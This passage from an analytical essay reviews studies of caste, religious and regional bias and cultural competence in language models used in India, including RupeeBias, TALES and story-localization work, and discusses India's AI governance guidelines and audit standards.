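Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, provide much better evidence. They wrote 39,150 requests for advice from Indian technology workers about salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices, in English and in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online. Each set of requests was identical except for one detail, such as caste, religion or home region. They sent them to nine models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Indian model Sarvam 105B, and measured the gap between two answers as a share of their average:

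gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

Suggested salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees, for example, differ by 20%. The average gap across all the comparisons was 20.2%.

The formula behind this figure ignores which group got the lower number, so random variation in the answers would also raise it. Nair and colleagues therefore checked whether the same groups consistently got lower numbers, and they report systematic differences for all six kinds of identity they tested. In most of the requests, the user also states the identity outright, which few people would do when asking about a salary. Even so, if an answer depends on caste at all, two equally qualified people can enter a negotiation with different ideas of what salary they should get.

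These studies used different tests, so their numbers cannot be combined to show a trend. Tomar and colleagues found somewhat less bias in larger Llama and Sarvam models but more in a larger Gemma model, so increasing a model's size does not reliably reduce bias.

### Does a list of stereotypes measure harm?

SPICE includes the beliefs that Jains are vegetarian and that Muslims are terrorists. A test that counts each as one stereotype treats them as equally bad. Offensiveness ratings help, but a mild belief can still do damage in some contexts, and a vile one may never affect a decision. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) describes studies that asked people how harmful they found particular errors. In one, participants' ratings of the harm to themselves and to society were closely correlated. Researchers could take the same approach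 with the groups listed in Indian collections.

Some harms involve no stereotype. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for stories set in several Indian states and compared the characters' castes with those of the population. The General castes, which fall outside the disadvantaged categories, were over-represented by 23 percentage points in Tamil Nadu and 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for more variety did not reliably help. A test using stereotype tuples would miss this imbalance if the stories contained no insults. It would also miss an example from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, in which Gemini polished the email of a man who had described himself as "a Dalit researcher" and removed the word "Dalit".

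A tester has to look at models' decisions to find out whether people lose something. RupeeBias tests decisions about pay. *Sima AIunty* (2026) tests decisions about matchmaking, and reports that models sharply excluded Dalit partners. The prompts asked each model to judge as a person of a given caste from a traditional family would, so some of the prejudice may have been role-play. But differences by caste persisted even when the prompts told the models to ignore caste.

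Stereotype lists are still useful for this work. Nair and colleagues took most of their caste, religious and regional groups from the set Nawale and colleagues had compiled, and a tester who knows the common prejudices has a better idea of which decisions to check. But the lists can't show that a model is unbiased. Jha and colleagues say that people should use SeeGULL for diagnosis and research and "not as benchmarks to prove lack of bias", and Dev and colleagues warn against using SPICE to claim that a model is fit for use across India. A model that repeats none of the listed stereotypes may still repeat others that the 655 students didn't mention. And because the lists are public, a developer can train a model to pass them, or do so by accident, as may have happened with Sarvam and BBQ.

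## 2024 to 2026: how models portray cultures, and what this asks of AI governance

At Carnegie Mellon, Bhatt moved from studying whether models treat groups unequally to studying how well they write for and about people of different cultures, an ability she calls cultural competence. A model could do well on all the bias tests described so far and still do badly at this. For example, it might insult nobody and give everyone the same salary advice, but set every story about an Indian child in a village with a mango tree.

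### Changing the nationality in a prompt

Researchers had mostly tested models' cultural knowledge with quizzes and opinion surveys. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, examined how models use that knowledge in writing. They asked six models for children's stories on 35 topics and explanations of 345 others, varying only the reader's nationality (193 in all). Texts for different nationalities varied more than repeated texts for the same one, and they contained local names and institutions. For example, an explanation of politics for an Indian reader would mention the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament.

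The two researchers then checked whether countries with similar values got similar texts. For each country, they ranked the others twice, once by how closely the wording matched and once by how close the countries' values were in international surveys. The rankings were barely correlated, slightly positively with one survey and slightly negatively with another. Bhatt and Diaz conclude that a model's answers to a values questionnaire are a poor guide to how it will write for people.

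The warning is reasonable, but the test is weak. Two countries with similar values still have different names, foods and parliaments, so their texts could share few words even if a model conveyed the values perfectly. The study also lacked a systematic human assessment of whether the texts were accurate or welcome.

Bhatt then co-wrote a broader position paper, *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025). *Culture is Everywhere* mainly criticizes researchers for testing culture as trivia and treating everything else as neutral. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A model can answer a question about this custom correctly and still omit the remark when someone asks for an email, and a standard test of email writing would not detect the omission. Bhatt drafted the part on what to test, which extends her 2022 argument about Western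 categories to the choice of tasks in general.

Oh and colleagues offer no experiments of their own, but they draw some examples from measurements, including an earlier finding that 28% of MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. Other research supports their preference for local material over translations. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites a Danish project in which data from native speakers worked better than automatic translations for testing cultural awareness.

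### What Indian readers objected to

If quizzes miss how models use their knowledge, people need to read what the models write. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, organized this on a large scale in India. They began by asking what counts as a mistake. Nine people in three focus groups and 15 in individual surveys read stories that GPT-4 had set in their home regions, and marked whatever seemed wrong. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories:

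| Category | Example from the stories |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls selling chicken near the Golden Temple, against religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | A South Indian household waking to the smell of filter coffee |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" instead of a particular dish |
| Factual error | Drought-prone Latur described as known for agricultural prosperity |
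| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Phuphaji", a word for an uncle, used for an aunt |
| Logical error | A Hindu temple whose priest is called Father Thomas |

For the main study, the team recruited 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras. Each read five stories set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. Their subjects included a market visit, a wedding and a young person torn between tradition and their own wishes. Six models generated the 540 stories: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Aya.

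The annotators marked 2,925 problems. They found at least one in 88% of the stories and 5.42 per story on average, or about one in every five sentences. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more problems than those in English, and stories in nine languages for which models have less training text, such as Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, had about four times as many as those in English. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more problem than those set in cities of over a million.

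The increase in Indian languages came mainly from language errors. Cultural inaccuracies, however, fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the languages with the least text. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the fall to stories mentioning fewer culturally specific things, such as dishes, clothes and rituals. But the median fell by only 11 such items per story, and the models' averages ranged from about 46 to 87, so the drop seems too small to explain why inaccuracies halved. Perhaps annotators who had to correct a lot of grammar paid less attention to cultural mistakes.

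A count of problems can also mislead when stories differ in length. Llama had the fewest problems per story (3.5, against 3.9 for Gemini) and the fewest culturally specific items, apparently because its stories were shorter. In the team's figures, Llama and Gemini both used 2.1 such items per sentence, the highest rate of the six models. Gemini made fewer mistakes per sentence than Llama, and readers found its stories the easiest to relate to. The team suggests that Llama may avoid mistakes by writing generic stories, but that description fits Gemma better, at 1.1 items per sentence.

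### Knowing a custom and using it

A model might put the wrong dish on a wedding table because it lacks information about the custom, or because it has the information but fails to use it. To find out which, the team turned the annotators' corrections into 1,683 questions that make sense without the story. In one story, a statue of the Manipuri hero Paona Brajabashi stood at the Polo Ground. The annotator objected that it is at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the team turned the correction into a question about where the statue is.

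The models averaged 76.9% on these questions in English, better than they should have done if ignorance had caused most of the mistakes. Some of the questions came from other models' mistakes, but counting only questions from each model's own stories, the average was still 76%. Most of the time, a model could correctly answer a question about something it had got wrong while writing.

Guessing on all the English multiple-choice and true/false questions would give a score of only about 20% on the whole set. A better objection is that a question can hint at the problem. Asking which dish people don't serve at weddings in Odisha reveals that one of the dishes is wrong, whereas a model writing a wedding scene has to spot the mistake without that hint. That fits the team's explanation, since missing the mistake is a way of failing to apply knowledge. In Indian languages the average was only 59.8%,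 so missing knowledge probably explains more of the mistakes there.

If models already know many of the facts, developers may gain less from adding more facts about India to the training data than from having the model check a draft. For the same reason, a good quiz score is weak evidence that a model will portray people accurately.

### How much weight the 88% can bear

The headline figure of 88% is the share of stories in which a local reader found something to object to. It includes spelling mistakes and plot holes that have nothing to do with India. It also includes clichés, unlikely scenes and vague descriptions, which were described in the annotators' instructions as "not necessarily errors".

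Each story usually had just one reader, since 108 people reading five stories each accounts for all 540. Local readers can disagree or be mistaken. In the first stage, one participant called a camel ride into the desert beyond Jodhpur a factual error, although people commonly describe the city as being on the edge of the Thar Desert. With several readers per story, the team could have separated mistakes that most locals recognize from personal reactions.

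The study also has no human-written stories for comparison. A novelist from Delhi writing about a village in Manipur would make mistakes too, and readers asked to look for problems might mark some even in a story by a neighbour. So the study can compare models, languages and places, but it can't show that models portray India worse than people do. Developers have since replaced the models, so the exact rates are out of date.

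The omission of caste is more surprising, given Bhatt's earlier work. The prompts in the main study specified a place but not a caste or religion, and the team asked annotators for their region and, optionally, their age, gender and religion, but not their caste. The results therefore can't show how models portray Dalits, or whether Dalit readers would object to different things.

### The same story with different names

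In the workshop paper *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models write different stories for different countries or one story with the names changed. They used five models, the newest from 2025, to generate children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text, which it did almost perfectly. Then they hid the words most closely tied to each nationality, such as "Arjun" or "cricket". After they hid 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than chance.

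With the local words hidden, the stories were more alike across countries than the originals. Bhatt and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared template into which the models insert local words. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Stories for different countries still had few exact phrases in common. For GPT-4o Mini, the overlap in four-word sequences rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. Stories for the same country also remained more alike than stories for different countries, so some national differences survived. Counting shared phrases also can't detect when two stories have the same plot in different words, which is what a reader would most likely mean by a template.

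The paper also reports that the local words for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, were offensive on average. This finding relies on offensiveness ratings from SeeGULL, which came only from North Americans. It may also rest on very few words, since all ten of the highest country scores for GPT-4o Mini are multiples of one third, which is what a single word with three raters would produce.

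### What an audit would have to settle

Bhatt's recommendations are mostly for researchers and developers. She and her co-authors want communities to help design tests, and want researchers to ask whether users welcome cultural adaptation. Bhagat and colleagues add that a model unsure of a local custom could ask the user, decline or offer several versions. These papers do not propose rules for regulators, so any implications for governance are inferred from their evidence.

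An auditor would first need a list of groups that fits the places where people use the system. For a hiring tool in India, the list would include caste groups, and for a chatbot that writes about India, it would include people in small towns. An average over all Indians is not enough, because a good result for Mumbai can hide a bad one for a village in Odisha.

The judges should know the groups from experience, and there should be enough judges to show where they disagree. The auditor should also publish who the judges were. If nobody asked the judges' caste, readers need to know that before they accept a finding that a model portrays castes fairly.

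Tests also need to cover the languages people use. An English-only audit of the six story-writing models would have missed most of the problems in Telugu or Urdu. Auditors should report poor grammar and prejudice separately because they need different fixes.

Finally, the law that applies where people use a system should determine what counts as unlawful discrimination. In India, that law includes the rules on reservations. The auditor should state which legal standard the system has to meet.

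It is hard to judge from older documents whether developers already test in this way. Oh and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4 dealt mainly with Western-centred categories such as race and gender, but that report dates from 2023. A reader can check whether newer reports state which groups the developer tested, in which languages, and who judged the answers, details that a single overall bias score leaves out.

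### India's own guidelines

The Indian government has accepted much of the general argument. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* describes context as essential for fairness across the country's many languages and identities. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a committee appointed by the IT ministry goes further. It wants developers to test systems so that they do not discriminate against anyone, "including those from marginalised communities", and recommends a risk framework specific to India, locally relevant training data, and standard datasets for checking fairness in the Indian context. The stereotype collections and the questions from TALES could contribute to such datasets.

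The guidelines are much less specific about who must do what. The fairness principle does not list the marginalized communities, and the passage on vulnerable groups discusses children and women. The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage and relies on existing laws, sectoral regulators and voluntary measures such as transparency reports and self-certification. Another principle is that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. In December 2025, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) described the guidelines as "principle-based and not prescriptive".

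This leaves open the problem of accountability that the 2021 study raised. A company can comply with the spirit of the guidelines by testing for gender bias in English and publishing the result. The committee says some voluntary measures may later become mandatory, and a summary issued by the Press Information Bureau on 15 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India, lists common standards for fairness as a medium-term goal. The wording of the principles will matter less than whether those standards name caste and require tests in Indian languages.

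The committee also proposes a national database where people and organizations can report harm from AI. This would help with visible failures, such as a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error, but would do little about unequal advice. If a chatbot advises a Dalit engineer to ask for a low salary, she has no way of knowing that it would have suggested a higher figure to someone else, so she has nothing to report. Only a test that sends the chatbot both people's requests can reveal the difference, and someone has to be responsible for running it.

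### One standard or many

There is a good case for common global standards instead. If every country writes its own tests, nobody can tell whether a model is fairer in India than in Brazil, and developers can advertise whichever result looks best. A small country may also lack the researchers to build its own test, while a common one would give its people some protection.

Having local people judge what models write can cost less than it sounds. The 108 annotators in TALES received 1,000 rupees each, a little over $1,000 in total. That excludes recruitment, training and the researchers' time, which probably cost far more, and developers would have to repeat the work for many countries and every major model. Still, a company that sells a model across India can afford to pay a few hundred Indians to review the model's output.

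Asking the same translated questions in every country does not ensure that the results are comparable. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If readers in Japan and the US both gave a model's stories 3.3 out of 5, the Japanese readers might be more satisfied. A common method with local content would work better. Testers everywhere could change one detail of a request, measure the gap between the answers and disclose how the groups were chosen, while people in each country supplied the groups, names and situations. The results would still not be perfectly comparable, but readers could see why from the disclosures.

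Local standards can also protect local prejudice. A government might say that its culture does not consider discrimination against gay people or a religious minority unfair, and ask developers not to test for it. Even without government pressure, a test based on majority opinion could miss caste bias, as Pew's survey suggested. Oh and colleagues say they do not advocate "an uncritical acceptance of all cultural norms", but they give no rule for deciding which norms to reject.

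Human rights can set a minimum standard. A country could add groups to the tests and decide what forms discrimination takes there, but it could not remove protection from anyone. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that India has joined, prohibits discrimination on grounds including religion, social origin and birth. India's own constitution bars the state from discriminating by caste and abolishes untouchability. A tester who includes caste is therefore not imposing a foreign value on India, even if many Indians think the problem is small.

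A human rights floor would not settle every dispute. The UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination reads the treaty's ban on discrimination by "descent" as covering caste, and the Indian government has long rejected that reading. Human rights also don't determine how large a quota should be or whether filter coffee is a cliché. Those decisions would remain with national law and local readers, but a developer could not use them as a reason to leave Dalits out of the test.
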